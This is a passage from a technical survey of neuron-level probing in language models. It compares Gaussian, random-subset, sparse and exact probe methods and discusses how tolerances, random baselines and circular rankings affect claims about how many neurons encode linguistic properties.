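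### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues made greedy selection affordable with a probe that they fit only once. For each label $v$, they assume that the activations of the words with that label follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean vector $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. The frequency of each label gives $p(v)$, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label for a new word:

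$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\, \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}.$$

To get the probe for a subset, one deletes the other neurons' entries from each mean vector and their rows and columns from each covariance matrix. Nothing needs refitting, because the means and covariances of the remaining neurons don't depend on the deleted ones. A logistic regression does need refitting, because a neuron's best weight can depend on which other neurons are included. In the earlier example, neuron A's best weight was 5.26 alongside neuron B but is 1 without it, so deleting B and keeping A's old weight would make the probe's predictions far too confident.

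The selection still requires evaluating about 37,000 subsets, but each evaluation takes only arithmetic on matrices with at most 50 rows. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit the Gaussians on training data, chose neurons by their log-likelihood on validation data and measured the result on test data. They applied this to the final layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. They kept adding neurons until they had 50, even when the validation log-likelihood fell, because some neurons lower the log-likelihood but raise accuracy.

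The Gaussian probe can also use neurons that a linear probe cannot, such as the neuron described earlier that stays near 0 on present verbs and takes values near $-2$ or $+2$ on past verbs. The probe has a separate covariance matrix for each label, so it can capture this neuron's much larger variance on past verbs and learn that values far from zero indicate the past.

Those matrices are large. For 768 neurons, each has 295,296 distinct entries, and if a label has fewer words than there are neurons, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse and the formula breaks down. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a prior, a distribution over plausible means and covariances before any data, and use the most probable parameters after seeing the data. They chose a standard prior for Gaussians, the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart, centered on the sample mean and on the sample covariance matrix with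 its off-diagonal entries set to zero. With their settings, the estimate for a label with $N$ words and $d$ neurons works out to

$$\Sigma_v = \frac{N \hat\Sigma_v + \operatorname{diag}(\hat\Sigma_v)}{N + 2d + 4},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_v$ is the sample covariance. The added diagonal makes the matrix invertible. But the denominator also shrinks the variances. For $d = 768$, a label with 1,540 training words gets only half its sample variance, so the fitted Gaussians are too narrow for rare labels and the probe can become too confident.

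A more basic problem is that real activations are often not Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two dimensions of fastText, an older set of word vectors, that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but clearly not jointly Gaussian. They found this pair only when they fitted a mixture of a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed Cauchy instead of a Gaussian. An informative neuron can therefore rank low because the probe models its activations badly.

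Poor modeling can also distort the top-k curve. Adding a neuron cannot reduce the information in a set, but the Gaussian probe's estimate of that information often began to fall once enough neurons were added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the highest estimate reached so far, which makes the curve level off where the raw estimate falls. The property may then look more localized than it is, because the curve can flatten when the Gaussian model stops fitting well, even if the remaining neurons are informative.

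### One probe trained on random subsets

Stańczak and colleagues want a single probe that works on any subset of neurons without assuming Gaussian activations. They train one set of parameters $\theta$ on many randomly drawn subsets, setting the other neurons to zero each time. Their probe is linear in the main experiments, but the method also works with small neural networks.

They treat the subset as a hidden variable and average the probe's predictions over all possible subsets:

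$$p_\theta(l \mid h) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} p_\theta(l \mid S, h)\, p(S),$$

where $p(S)$ gives every subset the same probability. For BERT the sum has $2^{768}$ terms, so they maximize a lower bound on its logarithm instead. The bound uses a second distribution over subsets, $q_\phi(S)$, from which it is easy to draw samples:

$$\sum_n \Big( \mathbb{E}_{S \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(l_n, S \mid h_n)\big] + H(q_\phi) \Big).$$

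The first term is large when the subsets drawn from $q_\phi$ predict the labels well. The second is the entropy of $q_\phi$, which is larger when the draws are more varied, so it discourages training on only a few good subsets. Each training step draws five subsets and uses them to adjust both $\theta$ and $\phi$. In practice, Stańczak and colleagues multiplied the entropy by 0.01, which reduced how strongly it encouraged varied draws and slightly improved the results.

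They tried two ways of drawing subsets. Poisson sampling includes or excludes each neuron independently, with a learned probability. Conditional Poisson sampling first picks a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size, so the probe trains on small subsets more often. If each of 768 neurons had a 50% chance of being included under Poisson sampling, nearly all subsets would have between 340 and 430 neurons, and the probe would almost never train on a subset as small as ten. Under conditional Poisson sampling, about one subset in fifteen has 50 neurons or fewer.

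Stańczak and colleagues compared these probes with the Gaussian probe and with the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues, which they trained on all neurons and then masked. They tested 29 combinations of language and property in multilingual BERT, using 100 random subsets of each size. Their main measure was normalized mutual information, which is the estimated information about the label divided by the label's entropy. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than predicting from the label frequencies. It can be negative because confident mistakes can raise a probe's average loss above the label's entropy. If past and present are equally common, the entropy is one bit, but a probe that gives the true label a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about ten bits on that example.

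| Probe | Information, 10 neurons | 50 | 250 | Accuracy, 10 neurons | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 66% | 73% | 86% |
| Linear, masked | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 51% | 59% | 77% |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | 69% | 80% | 88% |

The conditional Poisson probe clearly improves on the masked linear probe, but whether it beats the Gaussian probe depends on the measure. The Gaussian probe is more accurate at all three subset sizes, but its wrong predictions are often extremely confident, which sharply lowers its information estimate.

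These figures come from random subsets, but localization is a question about selected ones. When Stańczak and colleagues used each probe for greedy selection, the conditional Poisson and Gaussian probes performed similarly on small subsets, with the Gaussian probe slightly ahead on information. The conditional Poisson probe was much better only on larger subsets, so its advantage is smallest when a researcher is looking for a handful of neurons.

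Sharing one set of parameters also lowers the probe's accuracy. On six of the 29 combinations, Stańczak and colleagues retrained a probe for every random subset. With 50 neurons, the retrained probes averaged 75% accuracy and the conditional Poisson probe 65%. With 500, they averaged 93% and 90%. A top-k curve from the shared probe may therefore rise more slowly than the information in the neurons would allow, making a property look more distributed than it is. The Gaussian curve has the opposite distortion.

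### Optimal sparse probing

Although the subset problem is NP-hard, computers can solve some cases exactly. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) describes a method that does this for linear classifiers. It minimizes the training loss plus an L2 penalty, with at most $k$ nonzero weights.

Write a subset as a vector $s$ with a 1 for each chosen neuron and a 0 for every other, and let $c(s)$ be the lowest cost that a classifier on those neurons can reach. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that $c$ extends to a convex function, which never falls below its tangents. Training on one subset $s_1$ therefore gives a lower limit on the cost of every other subset:

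$$c(s) \geq c(s_1) + \nabla c(s_1) \cdot (s - s_1).$$

The algorithm trains on a starting subset and records this limit. It then picks the subset that could have the lowest loss given all the limits so far, trains on it and adds the new limit. Once the lowest possible loss equals the lowest loss found, no better subset can exist. In the worst case the algorithm must try an enormous number of subsets, but it often stops early.

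On artificial data, the exact method solved problems with tens of thousands of examples and features within minutes. When there were too few examples, it ran for a long time and returned the wrong features. With enough examples, it found exactly the right ones, while the lasso found them but still added irrelevant ones. To classify lung cancers from real data on the activity of 14,858 genes, the exact method selected 50 genes with a logistic loss and 30 with a different loss, while the lasso selected 171 for similar accuracy. *Cost-Sensitive Best Subset Selection for Logistic Regression* (2023) also found that exact selection was possible when there were enough cases per feature and no errors in the labels.

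Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to language models under the name *optimal sparse probing*. They train a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for examples it classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. The algorithm selects the neurons, and they then train a logistic regression on those neurons to get the final score.

A layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 feed-forward neurons, but the exact search considered only the 50 with the largest mean differences. If the search finished within its 60-second limit, it proved that no other set of at most $k$ of those 50 neurons had a lower penalized loss on the training data. Another set could still do better on held-out data, with a different penalty, or with neurons outside those 50. For larger $k$, the search often reached the time limit and so did not prove optimality. Gurnee and colleagues note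 that the penalty often had to be fairly strong for the algorithm to finish quickly.

The comparison uses F1 score, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the probe finds. Scores are averaged over models and features, using the best layer each time. With one neuron, exact search scored 0.831 and the mean-difference ranking scored 0.832. With eight, they scored 0.902 and 0.890, but a method based on logistic-regression weights reached 0.906. Exact search took 53 seconds on average, and the mean-difference ranking took 0.3 seconds.

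The simple ranking performed well, which suggests that elaborate searches often gain little. But the other methods also started by keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, so the comparison cannot show how often neurons with small mean differences predict well in combination.

### Adaptive thresholding

For larger subsets, Gurnee and colleagues propose *adaptive thresholding*. This method trains a logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties on many neurons and keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights. It then retrains on those neurons, drops the ones with the smallest absolute weights, and repeats. Each round leaves a smaller subset, so one run produces subsets of several sizes.

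Retraining updates the weights as the set shrinks. For example, once a neuron's near-copies are gone, its weight can rise to reflect its full importance. But a dropped neuron cannot return, so an early mistake affects every smaller subset.

Recent studies often use a simpler procedure. Wang and colleagues set the lasso penalty so that between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons have nonzero weights, then train a new probe with an L2 penalty on those neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald do much the same and credit the procedure to Gurnee and colleagues, although Gurnee and colleagues list L1 weights among existing scoring rules and propose the two methods above as new. So "sparse probing" can refer to quite different searches, most of which are not guaranteed to find the best subset.

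### A pair that greedy selection misses

Greedy selection can miss the best subset even with only three neurons. In this example, past and present verbs are equally common, and within each tense every neuron has normally distributed noise with variance 1. Neuron C has a mean difference of 1 between the tenses, and its noise is independent of the noise in the other two. Neurons $B_1$ and $B_2$ have mean differences of only 0.2 and $-0.2$, but their noise has a correlation of 0.99.

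For a set of neurons with mean differences $\delta$ and noise covariance $\Sigma$, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. C alone reaches 69.1%, and each of the other two reaches 54.0%. Greedy selection therefore starts with C. Adding $B_1$ or $B_2$ raises the accuracy only to 69.5%, because neither helps much without the other.

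The best pair is $B_1$ and $B_2$. Subtracting $B_2$ from $B_1$ cancels nearly all of their shared noise. The difference has averages 0.4 apart for the two tenses and a noise variance of $2 - 1.98 = 0.02$, so the averages are 2.83 standard deviations apart and the accuracy is 92.1%. Greedy selection cannot choose this pair because it picks C first and never drops a neuron it has picked.

Ranking neurons by weight makes the opposite mistake. The best linear probe on all three neurons gives C, $B_1$ and $B_2$ weights of 1, 20 and $-20$, so the ranking finds the right pair, but its first neuron alone is barely better than guessing.

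| Order of neurons | One neuron | Two neurons | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, $B_1$, $B_2$ (greedy or mean difference) | 69.1% | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| $B_1$, $B_2$, C (weights) | 54.0% | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| Best set of each size | 69.1% | 92.1% | 93.3% |

No ranking of these three neurons can be right at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, because the best single neuron is not in the best pair. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) explain in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that a ranking defines nested subsets, so its top two always include its top one. A high point on a top-k curve therefore shows that some $k$ neurons are sufficient, but a low point shows only that the $k$ highest-ranked neurons are not.

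Adaptive thresholding would find the pair if its penalties were weak, since C has the smallest weight and drops out first. Removing one more neuron would leave $B_1$ or $B_2$. The lasso would miss the pair because, as one relaxes its penalty, C enters first and $B_1$ and $B_2$ then enter together, so the number of selected neurons jumps from one to three.

Even exact search could fail here, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ need large weights, which an L2 penalty discourages. In a least-squares version of the probe, a penalty of strength 0.08 is enough to make C and $B_1$ the optimal pair, even though $B_1$ and $B_2$ would be far more accurate if the probe were retrained without the penalty.

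The example depends on an unusually strong correlation. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.99, $B_1$ and $B_2$ together would reach only 67%, and greedy selection would be right to keep C. The pair is the best choice only when the correlation is above about 0.92.

Ranking neurons individually gives the best subset of every size if each neuron's noise is normal, independent of the other neurons' noise, and has the same variance for both labels. Each neuron then adds its squared mean difference, divided by its variance, to the quantity under the square root, so the best $k$ neurons are the $k$ with the largest contributions. Guyon and Elisseeff cite this as a case where ranking is optimal. They add that ranking can be preferable even when it is not optimal, because scoring variables one at a time is less prone to overfitting than searching through many subsets.

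However, independent noise alone is not enough, as Cover (1974) showed with binary measurements in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*. Suppose neuron P indicates the correct tense for 80% of past verbs and 80% of present verbs. Neurons $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ each switch on for half of the past verbs and never for present verbs, and all three neurons are independent within each tense. P is the best single neuron, with 80% accuracy compared with 75% for $Q_1$ or $Q_2$. Adding $Q_1$ or $Q_2$ to P gives 85%, but $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ together reach 87.5%, because they miss only the quarter of past verbs for which neither switches on.

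## Counting how many neurons are enough

Published counts of the neurons that encode a linguistic property range from two to about three thousand. Some of that range reflects real differences between properties and between models, but much of it comes from the rule each study used to decide when a set of neurons was large enough.

### Neurons per label

The earliest of these counts used a probe's weights instead of its accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues trained a penalized linear probe on the 2,000 neurons in the encoder of a translation system. For each label, they counted the fewest neurons whose absolute weights added up to at least 25% of the label's total. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons. Wh-adverbs such as "when", German postpositions and the full stop took fewer than ten. Among labels for meaning, the names of months took only a couple of neurons, while locations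 took many. They concluded that open classes of words, which readily accept new members, are distributed and that closed classes are localized.

If the 40 highest-weighted neurons hold 25% of a label's weight, the other 75% must be spread over at least 120 more, because none of those can have a larger weight than any of the top 40. The count doesn't measure how well the 40 neurons alone would predict the label.

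A bigger problem is that the count depends on the regularizer. In the earlier vector with a hundred copies of one tense neuron, reaching 25% of the weight takes 25 neurons under ridge but may take only one under the lasso, even though both probes predict tense equally well.

A label's frequency also affects the count. An L1 penalty leaves fewer nonzero weights when there are fewer examples, as in Blicharz and Grunwald's experiments, so a rare label could look localized even if its information were spread as widely as information about nouns.

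In 2020, Durrani and colleagues counted neurons per label in four pretrained language models and found that interjections took few neurons in all of them. Interjections are very rare in the newspaper text they used, so the penalty alone would be expected to produce this result. But the word "to", which has its own part-of-speech tag and is very common, also took few neurons, and plural proper nouns, which are uncommon, took many, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The tag for "to" may take few neurons because it covers a single word, and any neuron that responds to that word identifies the tag. The same goes for the full stop in the translation system. These labels may be easy to localize because they require so little grammatical knowledge.

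Durrani and colleagues also used the counts to compare models. XLNet, a 2019 model the same size as BERT, needed far fewer neurons per label than the others, but about as many for the whole part-of-speech task. They inferred that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to particular labels. The arithmetic supports this if the counts are right. The task has 44 tags and needed 400 neurons, which is about nine per tag if no tags share neurons. If each tag needed 30 neurons, the average neuron in the set would serve more than three tags.

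For this task, the automated search chose the same penalties for XLNet and BERT, so different penalties cannot explain the gap between them. But a penalty affects neurons with large activations less, so the same penalties may still have been stricter for one model than for the other.

### Stopping within a tolerance

Counting by accuracy avoids some of these problems because the count no longer depends directly on the size of the weights. For each task, Durrani and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together. They then retrained a probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the neurons at a time until its accuracy was within the tolerance of the accuracy with all neurons.

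Besides BERT and XLNet, they examined ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, and T-ELMo, a version of it built as a transformer. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging (labels for meaning, such as location or event), chunking (marking where phrases begin and continue) and CCG supertagging. With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, they needed these numbers of neurons:

| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
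|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |
| *All neurons* | | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

Durrani and colleagues concluded that properties of single words are localized in fewer neurons than syntax. Chunking needs at least twice as many neurons as part-of-speech tagging, even though it has half as many labels. The number of labels therefore can't explain chunking's higher count, though it might explain why CCG supertagging needs more neurons. Chunking also had much less training data, 8,881 sentences compared with 36,557 for part-of-speech tagging, which may have affected its count.

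They then repeated the procedure with a tolerance of 2 points. For CCG supertagging, the counts changed a great deal:

| Tolerance | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |
| 2 points | 698 (7%) | 734 (7%) | 716 (10%) | 675 (22%) |

With the strict tolerance, T-ELMo needs more than twice as many neurons as ELMo, which would suggest that it distributes syntax much more widely. With the loose tolerance, all four models need about 700 neurons, and T-ELMo needs slightly fewer than XLNet. The models differ almost entirely in how many neurons they need for the last point and a half of accuracy.

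The ordering of the tasks is more robust. In every model and with both tolerances, chunking and CCG supertagging need more neurons than the two word-level tasks, but the size of the difference varies. In BERT, CCG supertagging needs 3.75 times as many neurons as part-of-speech tagging with the strict tolerance and 2.8 times as many with the loose one.

Strict tolerances also make the count sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. On the test data, BERT's 698 neurons scored 91.73% on CCG supertagging and its 1,500 neurons scored 92.36%. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points per hundred neurons, so a difference of 0.1 points between two training runs could change the count by more than a hundred. The 698 neurons scored 0.43 points below the full set's 92.16%, which already meets the strict tolerance for which the procedure selected 1,500. Durrani and colleagues probably decided when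 to stop on separate development data, which would explain the mismatch. ELMo's 675 neurons fell short of their tolerance, scoring 2.11 points below the full set.

For semantic tagging in XLNet, the procedure selected 400 neurons with either tolerance, yet the two sets scored 92.62% and 90.92%. This difference is harder to explain, because the same number of neurons from the same ranking should have given nearly the same accuracy.

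The full set is also an imperfect reference point. In BERT, 1,500 selected neurons did slightly better than all 9,984, and selected neurons also beat the full set in several other cases. A CCG probe on all of BERT's neurons has 12.7 million weights, which makes overfitting likely. If the full probe overfits, its accuracy falls and a smaller set can match it more easily, which makes the property look more localized than it is.

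### A property spread evenly over a hundred neurons

An artificial example shows how a tolerance can hide the way information is spread. Suppose that past and present verbs are equally common and that 100 neurons carry tense. Each has a mean difference of 0.3 between the tenses and normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the noise in one neuron is independent of the noise in the others. By the formula for the best possible accuracy in the last section, any $k$ of these neurons reach

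$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{k \times 0.3^2}\right) = \Phi(0.15\sqrt{k}).$$

| Neurons | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 83 | 96 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 68.2% | 77.3% | 85.6% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 93.3% |

Every neuron contributes the same amount, so the property is as evenly distributed as it can be. Yet 42 of the 100 neurons are enough to come within 10 points of the full accuracy, 83 are enough to come within 2 points, and 96 are enough to come within 0.5 points. These counts are below 100 because each added neuron raises accuracy less than the one before, even though it carries as much information.

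Now suppose one neuron has a mean difference of 2.85 and a hundred others have a difference of 0.095 each. All 101 neurons together again reach 93.3%, but the strong one reaches 92.3% alone. The count is one neuron with a tolerance of 2 points but 52 with a tolerance of 0.5 points, because it takes 51 weak neurons to add half a point to the strong one's accuracy. Depending on the tolerance, one could correctly report that predicting tense takes a single neuron or more than fifty.

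Counting neurons at two tolerances is therefore much more informative than counting at one. In the even case, the strict count is only 1.16 times the loose one. In Durrani and colleagues' results for CCG supertagging, the ratio runs from 1.5 in ELMo to 3.3 in T-ELMo, so those curves have long, nearly flat tails. Such a tail could arise because many neurons each add a little information about every word, or because rare supertags may need their own neurons while affecting very few words in the test data. Counts for the whole task can't separate these explanations.

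### Counts and percentages

With the strict tolerance, part-of-speech tagging takes 400 neurons in BERT (4% of its neurons) and 368 in ELMo (12%). The property is about equally localized in the two models by count, but three times as widely distributed in ELMo by percentage.

The percentage of neurons needed can change without any change in how a model encodes the property. If every ELMo neuron were recorded twice, 368 neurons would still be enough, but they would be 6% of the total instead of 12%. Something similar may happen with BERT. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so neighboring layers share much of their content. Joining BERT's 13 layers into one long vector repeats much of the same information and lowers the percentage needed, while ELMo has only three layers to join.

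Counts have the opposite weakness. If the same information in the evenly spread property is divided among a thousand neurons, with a mean difference of 0.095 each, the full accuracy is still 93.3%, but it takes 823 neurons to come within 2 points of it instead of 83. The property is now ten times as distributed by count, though the percentage of neurons needed has hardly changed. The percentage is the better description if the question is how evenly the model uses the neurons it has.

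Comparing networks at a fixed percentage of neurons can therefore unfairly favor the larger one. Dalvi and colleagues retrained probes on the top and bottom tenths of the ranked neurons in their translation encoder and in a language model. Averaged over four tasks, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by 12.8 points in the translation system and by 25.5 points in the language model. They suggested that the translation system distributes information more widely, but added that the architectures might be responsible for the difference. The encoder reads sentences in both directions and the language model in only one, so if their layers are otherwise the same size, a tenth of the encoder is 200 neurons and a tenth of the language model is 100. Some of the gap may arise because a probe does worse with 100 low-ranked neurons than with 200.

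### Accuracy and information

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the widest survey of languages, and they used information instead of accuracy to judge how many neurons were enough. They applied greedy selection with their Gaussian probe to grammatical properties, such as tense, case and gender, in 36 languages. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. On average, encoding a property took about 35 BERT neurons and about 10 fastText dimensions. That is 5% of BERT's final layer and 3% of fastText's 300 dimensions, so the gap is much smaller by percentage than by count.

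Torroba Hennigen and colleagues judged where additional neurons brought diminishing returns on curves of normalized mutual information, the share of a label's uncertainty that the probe removes. They set no fixed tolerance. With two dimensions, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's value, but with 50 its lead was only 0.053. BERT thus needed more neurons but nearly caught up. This pattern held in almost all the languages, except the Indic ones, where BERT was already ahead with two neurons.

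The figure of 35 has two limitations. First, the selection stopped at 50 neurons, so the curves can't show how much more information the other 718 would have added. Accuracy on the full vector was little or no better than with 50 neurons, which suggests that the rest would have added little, at least for accuracy. Second, the figure comes from an average curve, which combines properties that need a handful of neurons with others that need many. For English tense, as described earlier, two neurons separate most past verbs from present ones.

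Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred mutual information to accuracy because accuracy can hide a probe's failure. In the Latin case described earlier, the probe only matched the majority baseline, and the normalized mutual information was close to zero.

The majority baseline matters even more when a study uses a tolerance. Suppose that the tolerance is 2 points, 95% of words have the same label, and a probe on all neurons reaches 96.5% accuracy. A probe with no neurons, which always guesses the common label, is within the tolerance, so the study would conclude that the property needs zero neurons.

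Accuracy can also miss information that neurons carry. Suppose that 10% of words have a rare label, and that a set of neurons separates out a third of all words, a group that includes every word with the rare label. Only 30% of the words in that group have the rare label, so the common label is still the best guess for every word, and accuracy is 90%, the same as without the neurons. Yet the neurons reduce the uncertainty about the label from 0.47 bits to 0.29 bits, a normalized mutual information of 0.37. A top-k curve for accuracy would stay flat while the neurons were adding useful information.

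Mutual information is zero for an uninformative set of neurons whatever the label frequencies, whereas a neuron count based on accuracy needs the majority baseline reported next to it. Mutual information is still an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because a few very confident mistakes can lower the estimate, as happened with the Gaussian probe on large subsets.

### What random neurons can do

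Even a small, carefully measured count needs a random baseline beside it. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of each model's neurons, either the top-ranked ones or a random set, and set the others to zero. Their probes then had these accuracies:

| Neurons kept | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, top 20% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| Part of speech, random 20% | 28% | 58% | 48% | 31% |
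| CCG supertags, top 20% | 75% | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| CCG supertags, random 20% | 71% | 64% | 68% | 41% |

In BERT, the neuron ranking makes a difference of 62 points for part-of-speech tagging but only 4 for CCG supertagging. Durrani and colleagues took this as a sign that information for complex tasks is more distributed and redundant.

The difference between the tasks may also come partly from the penalties used to train the probes. BERT's part-of-speech probe had an L1 penalty a hundred times as strong as its CCG probe's, so it probably put its weight on fewer neurons. The experiment masked neurons without retraining the probe, and a random fifth of the network contains only about a fifth of those neurons. A probe with its weight spread over many neurons loses less accuracy when some are masked. ELMo doesn't fit the pattern well, because the ranking makes a 27-point difference there for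 CCG supertagging too.

Fan and colleagues trained a new probe on each set of neurons, which removes this problem. They tested parts of speech in BERT one tag at a time, with as many words outside the tag as inside it, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Averaged over tags and layers, the accuracies were:

| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
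| Lasso weights | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Mean difference | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

A probe using 100 random neurons (last row) is as accurate as one using the 30 neurons with the largest mean differences, so the latter's accuracy doesn't show that a part of speech is localized in about 30 of the layer's 768 neurons. Ranking by mean difference reduces the number of neurons needed for 92% accuracy from 100 to 30, a factor of about three, not the factor of 26 suggested by comparing 30 with 768. The ridge ranking's advantage over random selection also falls from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 with 100. Fan and colleagues suspect that the random neurons do well partly because the probe memorizes words, which may also be true of the selected neurons.

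A high random baseline suggests redundancy, which is different from an even spread. In the earlier example, tense was spread evenly over a hundred neurons. If we add 668 neurons of pure noise to make a vector of 768, the best 20 neurons reach 75%, but 20 random neurons average only about 59%, because most of them are noise and the few informative ones are weak. When the hundred informative neurons were instead copies of one good neuron, 20 random neurons averaged 92%. Both vectors have a hundred informative neurons, but random sets do well only when any one of those neurons can replace the others.

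For some syntactic tasks, ranking neurons hardly helps. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models represent the grouping of words into phrases. The main model was RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more extensive training. In the simpler version of the chunking task, the probe predicts whether a word begins a phrase, is inside one, ends one or forms one by itself. In the harder version, it also predicts the type of phrase. Probes on all neurons scored 96.0% and 91.2% respectively. Matching those scores took 20–30% of the neurons (roughly 2,000 to 3,000), and it made little difference whether they were top-ranked, bottom-ranked or randomly chosen.

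That count is two to three times the thousand BERT neurons needed for chunking in the 2020 experiments. But Arps and colleagues used different labels and a stricter standard, looking for the same accuracy rather than accuracy within half a point. The small difference between top and bottom neurons is better evidence than the count that this information is distributed.

Arps and colleagues also had the probe predict the type of the smallest phrase that contains two given words. The probe received the vectors of both words side by side, so each neuron appeared twice in the ranking. On this task, random neurons sometimes did better than the same number of top-ranked ones, so a count based on such a ranking would exaggerate how many neurons are needed.

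The bottom of a ranking can change a lot while the top stays nearly the same. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, compared pretrained models with versions trained further on other tasks. They measured part-of-speech accuracy using the top and bottom 5% of neurons, about 500 each. The table shows accuracy before and after training on SST, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

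| Model | Top 5%, before | Top 5%, after | Bottom 5%, before | Bottom 5%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| RoBERTa | 96.7% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 60.4% |
| XLNet | 96.5% | 95.0% | 91.2% | 35.2% |

Before the additional training, the 500 lowest-ranked neurons in BERT scored within about a point of the 500 highest-ranked ones. With a tolerance of 2 points, these low-ranked neurons would count as enough to encode part of speech. In the 2020 experiments, the bottom fifth of BERT's neurons seemed to encode almost nothing, but those experiments used masking, while this one presumably retrained the probes.

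After the additional training, the top neurons in RoBERTa and XLNet were still almost as good as before, but the bottom neurons had lost much of their information about parts of speech. Counting how many top neurons are enough would have missed almost all of this change. Durrani and colleagues concluded that the information had become more localized and less redundant in these two models, while BERT had kept its redundancy.

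Wang and colleagues applied the random baseline to current models in their experiments on grammaticality. They trained their probes on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies they had damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. For every size of lasso-selected subset, they also trained probes on 30 random sets of that size and averaged the results.

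The smallest subsets contained 0.01% of the neurons, or about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B and 16 in Gemma-2-9B, the models with the fewest and most neurons. Even sets this small worked well, and random ones picked up some of the signal. On BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error, the selected neurons outperformed random ones by the most when the sets were smallest. The selected neurons came from many layers, especially the last, so a small count does not mean that the neurons are close together in the network.

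These ten or so neurons aren't directly comparable to the 400 needed for parts of speech in BERT, so the difference doesn't show that newer models localize grammar more. Wang and colleagues' probes make one yes-or-no decision per sentence, while a part-of-speech probe chooses among 44 tags for every word. Dividing 400 neurons by 44 tags gives about nine per tag, which is close to ten. "Working well" is also a looser standard than coming within half a point of full accuracy. The target was lower too, because probes with access to every neuron in the best layer reached an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.79 on BLiMP, where 0.5 is chance.

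## Separating a good ranking from a good probe

Several of the counts in the last section come from a probe that uses the neurons ranked highest by the same kind of probe. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that this circularity makes the results hard to interpret. A high score can come from well-chosen neurons or from a probe that would do well with almost any neurons.

### Grading a ranking with its own probe

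Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of a linear probe and then tested the ranking with a linear probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used their Gaussian probe for both steps. Suppose we want to know which of the two rankings is better. Write $A(f, r)$ for the accuracy of probe $f$ on the top $k$ neurons of ranking $r$, with $G$ for Gaussian and $L$ for linear. The difference between the two published procedures has two parts:

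$$A(G,G) - A(L,L) = \big[A(G,G) - A(L,G)\big] + \big[A(L,G) - A(L,L)\big].$$

The first bracket compares two probes on the same neurons, and the second compares two sets of neurons with the same probe. Only the second is about the rankings. Take these made-up accuracies for 50 neurons:

| | Weight ranking | Gaussian ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80% | 78% |
| Gaussian probe | 91% | 90% |

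Both probes do slightly better with the weight ranking than with the Gaussian ranking. If we tested each ranking only with its own probe, we would see 90% for the Gaussian ranking and 80% for the weight ranking, and wrongly conclude that the Gaussian ranking is much better, when the advantage comes entirely from the Gaussian probe.

A single top-k curve has the same problem. A property can look localized because the probe performs well even with a few mediocre neurons, or distributed because the probe makes poor use of good ones.

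### Two probes and seven rankings

To separate the two factors, Antverg and Belinkov tested every combination of two probes and seven rankings. They fitted a linear probe and a Gaussian probe to the top $k$ neurons in each ranking, for $k$ up to 150. The rankings were the weight ranking, the Gaussian ranking, the mean-difference ranking, the reverse of each (least relevant neurons first), and a random order. The mean-difference ranking comes from neither probe, so it gives neither an advantage.

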